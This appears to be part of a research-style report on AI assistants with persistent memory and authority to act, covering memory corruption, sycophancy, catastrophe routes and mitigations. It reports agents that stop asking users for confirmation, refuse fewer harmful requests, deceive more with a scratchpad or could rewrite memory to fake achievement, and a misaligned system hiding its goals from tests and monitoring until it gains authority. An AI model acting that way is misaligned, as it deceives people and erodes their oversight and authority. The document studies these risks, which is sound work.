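If a is 2% and c is 1%, two-thirds of the notes end up false, even though any single update is unlikely to damage a particular note. The share of false notes depends on how often errors enter compared with how often the agent corrects them.

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent that rewrote its own records in good faith could reach a state where 99% of them were false. A safeguard that admitted only records agreeing with the majority made the problem worse, because once most records were false, it accepted new falsehoods and rejected corrections.

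Checking whether a new memory is relevant, recent or original doesn't show whether it is true, because a false memory can be all three. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of an agent recording that Alice graduated in 2015 when the conversation said 2012. It proposes comparing each memory with its source before storing it. That would catch the wrong date, but not a false belief stated by the user, because the memory would match the source.

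*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeatedly rewriting summaries can gradually turn a mild preference into a strong one. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that notes derived from an original note remain in storage after it is deleted, so deleting the original may not undo the change.

Agents can also store false beliefs of their own, even when no user has misled them. *Honest Lying* (2026) examines agents that record a wrong explanation for failing at a task and keep acting on it despite contrary evidence. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent had noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. It was among the worst tower builders in its group. When the researchers erased the false belief from its notes, it built significantly taller towers. This is unusually clear evidence that the stored belief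 had hurt its performance, because only the notes changed.

### Whether memory can change an agent's goals

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd (2025) argues that stored beliefs could change more than individual answers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the full range of human abilities, and alignment means how well a system's goals match what people intended.

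Herd argues that developers will give agents memory because a worker who can't learn anything new is of little use in most jobs. Some of what the agents learn will then change how they apply their goals. Herd compares this to a child who becomes vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. The child may have cared about animals all along, but the new fact changes what that concern requires. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people and store that conclusion in memory. With no change in its training, it would then apply the same goals to those systems.

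This claim is about effective goals, the ones an agent's behaviour serves in practice. Herd accepts that most learning only helps an agent pursue its existing goals, and that changes to its effective goals could be good or bad. Long conversations may produce similar changes without lasting memory. Preventing only the harmful changes would be difficult, because the same process teaches an agent useful things, such as where to file a report.

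Herd also called for experiments on existing agents, and several are now relevant to the argument. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) sets out a suitable test, comparing a model's statements and choices of action before and after it accumulates material, including material not intended to persuade. The strongest result comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). After a coding agent built up a memory of past work, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another set-up, several models behaved unsafely only when they had memory.

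Herd's general claim that memory can change how an agent behaves after deployment therefore has good support. The notes about confirmation in Xu and colleagues' experiment fit it especially well, because an agent that stops asking for confirmation has changed how it balances finishing a task against respecting its user's authority.

The evidence for new goals is much weaker. An agent that recommends Sentimental Archiving is still trying to help the consultant, but has a false idea of what would help. One that refuses fewer harmful requests may have learned from its records that completing tasks is normal, without its goals changing. None of these experiments shows an agent reasoning its way to a new view of whom to serve, as the agent in Herd's example does. The distinction may matter less for safety than it seems, because a harmful instruction has the same effect under either explanation.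 It matters more for repair, because a change that exists only in the notes can in principle be undone by finding and deleting them.

### Faulty designs or a fault of memory

The main reply to these findings is that they reveal flaws in particular products. Bensal and colleagues conclude that the added sycophancy is "not an inherent cost of memory augmentation". When they replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of similar length that included what the assistant had said, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the system became slightly better at recalling facts.

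Other fixes work at different steps, and their side effects vary considerably:

| Fix | Sycophancy or harm before and after | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that include both sides (Bensal and colleagues) | 41.0% to 12.8% | Recall rose from 73.6% to 75.7% |
| A warning that memories may be mistaken (Bensal and colleagues) | 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| A strong instruction not to save the claim (Mao and colleagues, Hermes-Agent) | 35.3% to 29.3% | Not measured |
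| Treating every note as unverified (Mao and colleagues, Hermes-Agent) | 36.3% to 27.8% | Not measured |
| Reviewing changes and reversing risky ones (Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4) | Harm Score 5.53 to 0.05 | Reversed 59% of harmless changes |

The summaries are the best evidence that design matters, but they don't remove the whole effect. GPT-5.2 adopted the user's mistake about 6% of the time when given the full conversation and roughly half as often when given summaries. Bensal and colleagues also warn that their summary method can't reconcile old summaries with new information, so it would probably perform worse as the history grew.

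The instruction against saving reduced failures by more than the drop in saved notes would explain. Mao and colleagues tested it on one model, MiniMax-M3, and the share of runs in which the agent saved the claim fell by 8.6 percentage points. By their figures, a saved claim raised this model's failure rate by about 23 points, so preventing those notes should have lowered the rate by about 2 points, but it fell by 6. The instruction probably also made the agent more cautious about the claim, and the notes it still wrote were less likely to overstate it.

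Users' corrections work better before the system has stored the mistake. In MIST, most of the effect disappeared when users admitted a mistake before the software extracted its notes. In the agent benchmark, when users retracted a claim in conversation after the agent had saved it, failures fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to edit the note reduced them to 30.3%. Even then, three-quarters of the saved claims remained in the files, so the corrections may have helped because they appeared alongside the claims.

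Results from newer models also partly support the reply. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol, and most other model families improved too. But the failure rate fell mainly because newer agents were less likely to accept the claim in the first place. Across the four families that Mao and colleagues compared, the failure rate without a saved note fell from 47.3% in the older models to 16.8% in the newest. A saved note was associated with a failure rate 28.6 percentage points higher in the older models and still 24 points higher in the newest.

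## Do effects on individual users add up to a catastrophic risk?

An assistant that loses a saver £800 in interest has done a small harm. If it does the same to a million savers, the total loss is £800 million, which is serious, but a country can recover from it. People who study AI risk usually reserve "catastrophe" for something worse, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control over society.

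AI influence on individual users could lead to a catastrophe in at least three ways. Societies could gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they can't take back control. A system with bad goals could behave well until it has enough authority to pursue them. Or someone could steer many trusted assistants at once.

### Handing over decisions little by little

The first route is a gradual loss of human influence, which requires neither a hostile AI nor a single large mistake. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI systems will outcompete people in more and more roles, in both the economy and culture. As people become less central to these parts of society, they lose the ability to keep those parts in line with human values. For example, a government that depends on income tax has to care whether its citizens can work. If it taxed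 mainly AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest how personal use could feed into this. Before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Suppose one publisher's editors let an assistant choose which books to print, and this halves the publisher's costs. Rivals who still choose for themselves lose business. The kinds of books the assistant picks then spread because the publisher has lower costs, even if the editors would have wanted different ones.

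Delegation to AI systems would end in catastrophe only if it were widespread, led to outcomes people would not have chosen, and were very hard to reverse. The last condition is the most doubtful. People already leave route-finding to satellite navigation and wages to payroll software without losing control of society. Sharma and colleagues agree that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, citing someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

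Delegation becomes harder to reverse when nobody has the skill any more, or when going back means losing to a competitor. A saver can start checking their own accounts again in an afternoon, but a tax office that has employed no human assessors for 20 years would need much longer to go back. Oberman's model can't show how likely delegation is to become this hard to reverse, because it includes only one user and no competitors or institutions.

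### A system that waits for authority

A misaligned system may have a reason to be helpful at first, because it would lose access if it misbehaved early. To cause a catastrophe, it would also have to recognise when it has enough authority, and hide its goals from tests and monitoring until then. If it works as a personal assistant, it would probably have to coordinate many copies of itself too, since each copy can reach only one person's accounts. Persistent memory could help it keep to a plan between sessions, but might also leave written evidence of the plan.

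Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way. It says the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. On that view, personal assistants are not the main source of this risk.

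In October, METR published an outside review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

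The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions did not change during the company's checks.

A low risk estimate that depends on models' limited capabilities becomes less reliable as models become more capable. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

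Tests before release can also miss changes that happen afterwards. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with largely benign motives can develop dangerous ones while it is in use. The post is about AI that companies use internally, and it describes such a change as the most plausible way for an AI to become consistently hostile in the near future. Stored notes could cause this change, as Herd suggested, but the evidence that they give agents new goals is weak.

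### One controller, many assistants

The third route requires that someone can change what many assistants do, that users trust those assistants, and that there is enough time before anyone can respond. Whoever controls the assistants could be the company that owns the model, a government that pressures the company, or an intruder in the company's systems.

Companies already change many assistants at once. Anthropic did this when it made automatic review the default in Claude Code, though it announced the change and users could reverse it. A company could use similar means to secretly change, for instance, which banks an assistant recommends.

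Among a million users, someone would probably notice crude steering. Selective steering, like that of the model Williams and colleagues trained, is harder to spot. A controller with months of notes on each user could steer only the few most likely to respond.

Persuasion alone would rarely be catastrophic. An effect much smaller than those Hackenburg and colleagues measured could decide a close election, but the losing side could campaign again at the next one. To cause a catastrophe, the controller would have to use the first win to keep later elections from reversing it, perhaps by changing who can vote. A controller whose assistants can act would not need to persuade anyone, and could have them send a million payments or messages in an hour.

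Memory and authority contribute differently to each route:

| Route | What memory adds | What authority adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual handover | Makes the assistant more convenient, and so harder to give up | Lets decisions go ahead without anyone reviewing them |
| Misaligned system | Can carry a plan, or a changed view of its goals, into later sessions | Gives the system the means to do harm directly |
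| Deliberate steering | Helps the controller find the users who are easiest to influence | Lets the controller act through users' accounts |

### Why a shared model's mistakes don't cancel out

A shared model's mistakes cancel out less than those of independent advisers. How much less depends on how closely users' errors are related.

Let s be the standard deviation of one user's error, which is its typical size, and let r be the correlation between any two users' errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The errors are zero on average, so no one direction is more likely than the other. For N users, the variance of the sum of their errors is N × s² + N(N − 1) × r × s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

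variance = s² × (r + (1 − r) / N)

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same. With a million users and no correlation, the standard deviation of the average error is a thousandth of s. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 0.32 × s, the same as for ten independent users. Even with a correlation of 0.01, it is still a tenth of s.

Suppose that assistants typically misjudge by £2,000 how much money a saver should keep within reach. If the errors are independent, a million savers will together have about £2 million too much or too little in fixed accounts. If the correlation between any two savers' errors is 0.1, the total is about £630 million. Both the £2,000 and the 0.1 are invented for illustration.

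Persistent memory might make assistants' mistakes less correlated across users, since each user's assistant works from different notes. But assistants with different notes can still make the same mistakes. In one of the sycophancy studies described earlier, the same questions often led to sycophantic answers for most of the user profiles.

The formula shows only that having many users is no protection in itself. The savers could still move their £630 million next year. The formula also covers only accidental errors. A controller who steers every assistant in the same direction shifts the average by an amount that doesn't shrink at all as users are added.

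### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues drew their 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They published the study in January 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, later that year. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

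The scales measure how far a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, a conversation rates as severe for beliefs if Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot. It rates as severe for values if the user trusts only Claude's moral guidance, and for actions if the user hands Claude many decisions in different parts of life.

These ratings concern potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does next. For conversations rated moderate or severe, the researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

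| | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Values | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and appeared in fewer than 1% of those about software. According to Anthropic, users generally asked Claude for the verdicts and scripts, and usually accepted them with little resistance.

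Rates this low are hard to measure accurately. More than 95% of Opus's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a "moderate" conversation "severe" falls within that margin. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter removed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered, and someone who regrets taking advice may never come back to mention it. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

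Even so, in a service with 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 1,300 is about 76,000 a day.

The researchers studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people discuss can't fully explain the increase. But few people rate their conversations, and their reasons for doing so may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about code, so personal conversations make up more of the sample.

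Users gave high ratings to conversations with disempowering potential, but ratings were below average where there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had been distorted, often because those users expressed regret. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave high ratings, presumably because they still thought it was true. A company that relies on ratings may therefore miss delusions that users still hold, even if it learns about messages they regret.

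Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. They used it to score up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the highest-scoring replies didn't make disempowering answers much rarer or much more common. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't strongly encourage such answers, but doesn't eliminate them either.

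### Influence spread across many conversations

The study rated each conversation separately, so it could miss influence that builds up slowly. A saver might ask 200 small questions over a year and get a sensible answer to each. Every conversation might rate as none or mild, yet by the end of the year the saver may have stopped making their own financial decisions. Opus could detect that a user was handing over decisions in many parts of life only if the evidence appeared in a single conversation. Memory might leave even less evidence in each conversation, because a user who once wrote "you decide" doesn't need to write it again.

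Rates per conversation also don't show how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has 300 conversations a year. If the severe cases for beliefs, which occur in 1 in 1,300 conversations, are spread at random, about 21% of users will have at least one during the year. If they are concentrated in users who have 30 severe cases each, fewer than 1% of users will have any. The first pattern would suggest a small risk that most people share, and the second a serious problem for a few. These call for different responses, but the rate per conversation is the same in both.

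Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Tracking users across conversations would help detect these patterns, but it would also mean monitoring users more closely.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Researchers can also find out what long use has changed by taking the assistant away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal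 reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That is roughly the difference between an average person and someone less lonely than 54% of people. The two-week group also had more contact with people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10). There was no detectable effect on mood, wider wellbeing or hours worked.

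Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an AI. About 8% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned turning to people for such help, while 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. Using an assistant for practical tasks may therefore reduce human contact even if users don't want a substitute for friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 439 people twice, also linked heavier chatbot use to less in-person contact and, through that, to lower wellbeing, but it didn't randomly assign chatbot use, so it can't establish the cause.

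The experiment also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group, but usage data from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The usage data may have been too variable to detect a difference, but the self-reports may also have exaggerated the difference. Loneliness was self-reported too, so that result may have the same problem.

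The reduction in loneliness was greater for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while minutes of use per day made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. This fits the view that influence grows with the length of the relationship. However, early adopters may differ from later ones, and ChatGPT may have stored more about them, so this result doesn't distinguish the effect of habit from that of memory.

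For the gradual route, the experiment supports the idea that people give something up without deciding to, but it also suggests that individuals can get it back quickly. Participants in the two-week group found people to talk to within days, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. However, their friends and colleagues were still available and used to answering questions. The experiment took AI away from only a few hundred people across the United States, so it can't show what would happen if everyone around them had lost the habit too.

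### Reasons to expect little harm

Sceptics can point out that most measured effects of memory, personalised arguments and two weeks without AI are small, and that effects on opinion fade.

These results are good evidence against a rapid change in what ordinary users believe. They are much weaker evidence about the other two routes, because they come from assistants that nobody was deliberately steering and that had no reason to hide their goals.

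People also use several systems, and could switch more easily if they could take their memories with them. Suppose a million users are split equally among four models, and errors have a correlation of 0.1 between users of the same model and none between users of different models. The average correlation is then 0.025, and the standard deviation of the average error is half what it would be if everyone used one model. But models from different companies can fail on the same task. Most of the models that Yang tested failed on the one with the founder's email.

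Finally, institutions adapt, as Anthropic did when it restricted its evaluations after the false tip to the police. Banks, courts and newspapers have had to deal with new kinds of fraud and error. Such adaptation is probably the strongest reason to doubt the gradual route to catastrophe, because once people notice a harmful habit, they have many ways to discourage it.

Adaptation works less well if the institutions use the same models as the people they check. Suppose an assistant makes a dangerous mistake in 5% of transfers, and a bank's AI reviewer fails on 5% of transfers. If the failures are independent, both occur in 0.25% of transfers. If they have a correlation of 0.1, both occur in about 0.73%, almost three times as often. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a reviewer that uses the same model as the assistant can catch fewer mistakes than its error rate suggests.

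### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should keep the final say. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

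According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei responded to the Axios report by calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, but the gradual route to catastrophe includes intermediate cases. An assistant that fills in a housing benefit claim is completing a task, as are a council system that approves the claim and another that drafts next year's rules from this year's approvals. Together, these systems come close to governing, although nobody voted for them to do so. The council is still in charge if its staff can overrule the systems and know enough about housing to see when they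 should.

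## Which limits on memory and authority work, and what they cost

The right to overrule an AI system helps only after someone notices a mistake. Other limits apply earlier, by restricting what the system remembers about a person or may do for them.

Limits on memory and authority have to deal with four routes of influence. People can fall into the habit of following a system without checking it. What the system knows about its user can make its advice more persuasive. Distorted memory can make the advice wrong, and authority to act lets the system change things without persuading anyone. Most of the limits below affect only one or two of these routes, and most make the assistant less useful in some way.

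### Periodic resets

A reset deletes a system's stored memory between sessions. Armstrong proposed resets to disrupt an oracle's long-term plans, but they also make an ordinary agent easier to check. As Ding and colleagues explain, the designer of an agent that forgets everything between tasks can judge each task separately, by checking that its instructions are clean and its actions are authorised. If the agent keeps its memory, a malicious instruction saved in one session can take effect much later, and inspecting the current request won't reveal it.

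Resets delete true notes as well as false ones. With a monthly reset, a note written at a random time lasts 15 days on average. The saver in the earlier example mentioned the car plan three months before asking about the fixed account, so a monthly reset would have deleted it. A yearly reset would be more likely to keep it, but could leave a planted instruction in place for months. Giving each note its own expiry date would be more precise, though someone would have to choose the dates.

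Deleting notes also leaves the user's habits unchanged. To reset a habit, the user has to go without the assistant's help for a while, as the ChatGPT users did for two weeks.

Deleting an agent's notes also does not cancel its permissions. Ding and colleagues count credentials, scheduled triggers and unfinished purchases among the things an agent carries from one task to the next. A reset that clears only the notes could leave the agent with an active payment schedule and no record of why the saver set it up.

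### Ceilings on reliance

A cap would keep the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI system's advice below a fixed level. In Oberman's model, this limits how much the worst possible advice could harm the person. A company would have to measure that share to enforce the cap, but its logs don't record it. They record how often people accept suggestions, which, like Claude Code's approval rate, doesn't measure how carefully people check them.

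A company could occasionally give wrong advice and see whether the person follows it, much as Anthropic did when it put a dangerous command in front of paid testers. Suppose it wants to know one person's rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is about half, the number of tests it needs is:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

Someone who asks four questions a day would take 24 days to complete 96 tests, even if every question were a test. If one question in twenty were a test, it would take 480 days, and their reliance on the assistant could have changed a great deal by then. The tests would also require the company to give its customers bad advice on purpose. It could instead ask people for their own answer first and record how often they switch to the assistant's, but every tested question would then take longer.

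Measuring a group is much easier, because testing 96 randomly chosen users once each estimates the group's average reliance with the same precision. A company could track this and change its product if the average rose, but could still miss a small number of very dependent users.

Even if software could measure reliance perfectly, it couldn't make someone rely on it less. It can refuse questions, delay answers or ask the person to decide first. These measures would be hardest on people with few alternatives, such as the ChatGPT user who relied on it because doctors were hard to reach. Someone who reached one company's limit could also open a rival's app. Time limits are easy to enforce, but they restrict use rather than reliance, so a careful user who checks 50 answers a day would reach the limit sooner than someone who follows three without checking.

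### Permissions that expire

Authority is much easier to limit than memory because the software already records each permission. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* recommends treating authority as an adjustable setting. It advises requiring human approval for tasks with serious consequences and dividing access to critical systems so that no single agent has all of it.

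For example, the saver might let an agent move up to £500 at a time between their own accounts until 31 March. A program outside the model would check the amount, destination and date of every transfer and reject any that broke these limits, however good the model's reasons seemed.

An expiry date on a permission protects people who forget what they have allowed. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential can give access long after the user meant it to lapse. An agent that can renew its own access could also treat an old memory as consent to restore an expired permission. For example, its notes in April might still record that the saver is happy for it to move money every month.

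The record of permissions therefore has to be separate from the agent's memory, and only the user should be able to renew permissions. Ding and colleagues seem to express this idea in two of the properties they want agents to preserve, "authority monotonicity" and "scope non-expansion". These mean roughly that storing or rewriting a record should not give it more authority or a wider use than it first had. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested broke this rule when they turned a remark about one task into a lasting habit of asking for less confirmation.

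Expiry dates require some attention from users. Someone with ten permissions would get about 40 renewal requests a year if each permission lasted 90 days, and 520 if each lasted a week. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts, so people might approve frequent renewals without thinking. A permission that lapses while the saver is on holiday could also leave a bill unpaid.

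An expiry date doesn't limit what an agent does before that date, so a permission to transfer money also needs a limit on the total amount. With only a £500 limit per transfer, an agent could move all of a saver's £20,000 in 40 transfers.

Banks and other services also need to know which agent is making a request. The World Economic Forum describes protocols, including the Agent Name Service, that give agents verifiable identities. These could help a bank turn away an impostor, but a genuine agent acting on an outdated note would still pass the check.

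### Notes that users can read, correct and delete

A memory system can draw a false conclusion from a harmless remark. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) gives the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system concludes that the user is no longer allergic, and the mistake affects later recommendations.

Loomba and Leong, of the law firm ZwillGen, explain that existing privacy law applies to such notes. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. California's privacy law, the CCPA, also gives a right to correction and expressly counts inferences used to profile someone as personal information. A company can comply more easily for stored notes than for a model's weights, because the notes usually sit in a database that it can search and edit.

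Reading saved memories need not take long, since people who had any had about 32 each in the files that Dash and colleagues examined. However, ChatGPT's newer summary doesn't show everything the system may use, and people are likely to miss errors that sound plausible.

Deleting a note may not remove everything that came from it. According to Ding and colleagues, deletion in current systems changes what a search returns but doesn't erase the information. If the saver deletes a note about their preference for fixed accounts, a later summary may still describe them as a cautious person who likes fixed rates.

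Still, this limit reduces usefulness only slightly, because accurate notes also improve advice. Its main drawback is that users must spend time checking the notes, and it protects only those who do.

### Records that an agent cannot rewrite

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposed four principles for episodic memory, a record of particular events that an agent took part in:

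1. People should be able to interpret the memories, either directly, as text or video, or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users should be able to add or delete memories. They might delete a private conversation, or add an example of something the agent should avoid.
3. The memories should be in a format that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit their own memories.

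One of DeChant's concerns is that memory could help an agent deceive people, because keeping up a complicated lie requires knowing what it did and what it told them. DeChant cites an experiment that pressured GPT-4 to do something illegal in a simulation. GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. The scratchpad was only a crude form of memory, and the extra reasoning may explain the result, so this is weak evidence about records kept for months.

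The third principle gives users control they would otherwise lack. An agent with internet access can look up facts that its developers left out of its training, but not its own past unless someone has published it. Developers could withhold some memories to make it harder for an agent to learn, for example, when safety audits usually happen. DeChant accepts that detachable memory may be less capable, because human memories seem to be spread across many parts of the brain.

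The fourth principle, that agents should not edit their own memories, is meant to stop them from falsifying their records. If an agent's reward depends on what its memory shows it has achieved, changing the memory may be easier than doing the work. Claude and ChatGPT both rewrite their own notes, which conflicts with this principle but is useful when a user's plans change.

A ban on editing would prevent the gradual corruption described earlier, but it would also stop the agent from correcting a false note. Any error in the original record would remain until the user found it. Those errors could include exaggerations, which agents in the experiment by Mao and colleagues often added when they first saved a claim.

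DeChant would also stop agents from adding memories, which implies that some other process would have to record events. As a compromise, separate software could keep a log that the agent can't alter, and the agent could write working notes from it. Users could then compare the two. But a complete log is itself a privacy risk. DeChant warns that someone could use a household robot's memories to spy on the people it lives with, and that companies and governments might want them too.

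### Rules on which memories may affect a request

Even an accurate memory can be wrong for a particular question. Hu, Shuai and Chien (2026), in *Memory, Know Your Place*, tested a system called PLACE that controls both what an assistant stores and which memories reach the model. When a flight time changes, one part of PLACE replaces the old time and checks that the stored record is correct. Another part selects the memories that may affect a given question:

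Q = {m in R such that E(m, q, τ) = 1}

The model receives only stored memories that concern the right subject, are current and fall within their permitted scope. A search program therefore can't pass on a forbidden memory merely because it resembles the question.

The researchers added PLACE to Mem0, the memory product from the earlier experiments, and tested two small Qwen2.5 models. They used one scripted history of 302 turns and asked 48 questions. To detect leaks, they changed only irrelevant parts of the history and checked whether the answer changed. They counted leaks only where the stored facts needed for the question were correct, so some totals below are smaller than 48.

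| Rules in use | Stored facts, larger model (1 = all correct) | Leaks, larger model | Answer score, larger model | Answer score, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.488 | 2 of 28 | 0.682 | 0.451 |
| Storage rules only | 1.000 | 6 of 48 | 0.793 | 0.618 |
| Selection rules only | 0.488 | 0 of 28 | 0.653 | 0.410 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0 of 48 | 0.713 | 0.654 |

Adding the selection rules to the storage rules eliminated the leaks but lowered the larger model's answer score from 0.793 to 0.713. The smaller model's score rose slightly. Hu and colleagues don't explain the drop. Missing information is an unlikely cause, because in a separate test PLACE let through every memory the questions required.

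A stricter test required the stored facts, the selection of memories and the answer all to be correct. The larger model passed it on 67% of questions with both sets of rules and 42% with storage rules alone.

The perfect storage scores partly reflect the design of the experiment, because the researchers gave PLACE the meaning of each update and question. A real assistant would have to work out whether "move it to Friday" refers to a flight or a dentist's appointment. The experiment also used only one scripted history, so it is unclear how well the results would generalise.

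If the software had marked Sentimental Archiving as the organising consultant's personal preference, selection rules could exclude it from advice for clients. But they would not reject a false belief that was current and relevant. An overly strict rule could also leave out the plan to buy a car when the user asks about savings accounts, which matters because some of the most useful memories are ones the user didn't think to mention.

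### Taking memories to another company

People can leave an assistant more easily if they can take what it has stored about them to a new one. In March 2026 Google began offering a tool for this (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). Users copy a prompt from Gemini into their old assistant, which writes a summary of what it has stored about them, and then paste that summary into Gemini.

The summary carries the old system's picture of the user into the new one. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, points out that Google, in its demonstration, calls the pasted text "a durable synthesis" of someone's stored memories, though the person never wrote it. If the old assistant wrongly concluded that the saver dislikes risk, Gemini may start from the same mistake. The user can at least read and correct the text before pasting it.

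Users can also upload their full chat history, in files of up to 5 GB. A full history might carry over fewer distortions than a summary, since short memory profiles made several models more sycophantic than raw conversations did. But uploading it gives Google much more personal information, and the company may use imported chats to train its models, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The tool is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

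Copying memories to Gemini does not delete them from the old assistant, so two companies may have them. The tool transfers memories and chats but not bank logins, so the saver has to decide again what the new agent is allowed to do. The saver also has to revoke the old agent's access.

### Rules that companies write for their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This value bears directly on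 the habit of relying on AI advice, because people who can still decide for themselves are less likely to be harmed if the advice turns bad.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also describes the new Spec's detailed rules on memory. A model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference, and should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. If a payee's bank details have changed, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying. If a user has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal the pregnancy.

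These rules address several of the failures in the earlier experiments. The Spec also covers the kind of substitution that Yang studied. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. OpenAI also now lets users override the rule on controlling side effects, though Mowshowitz notes that this may make no practical difference.

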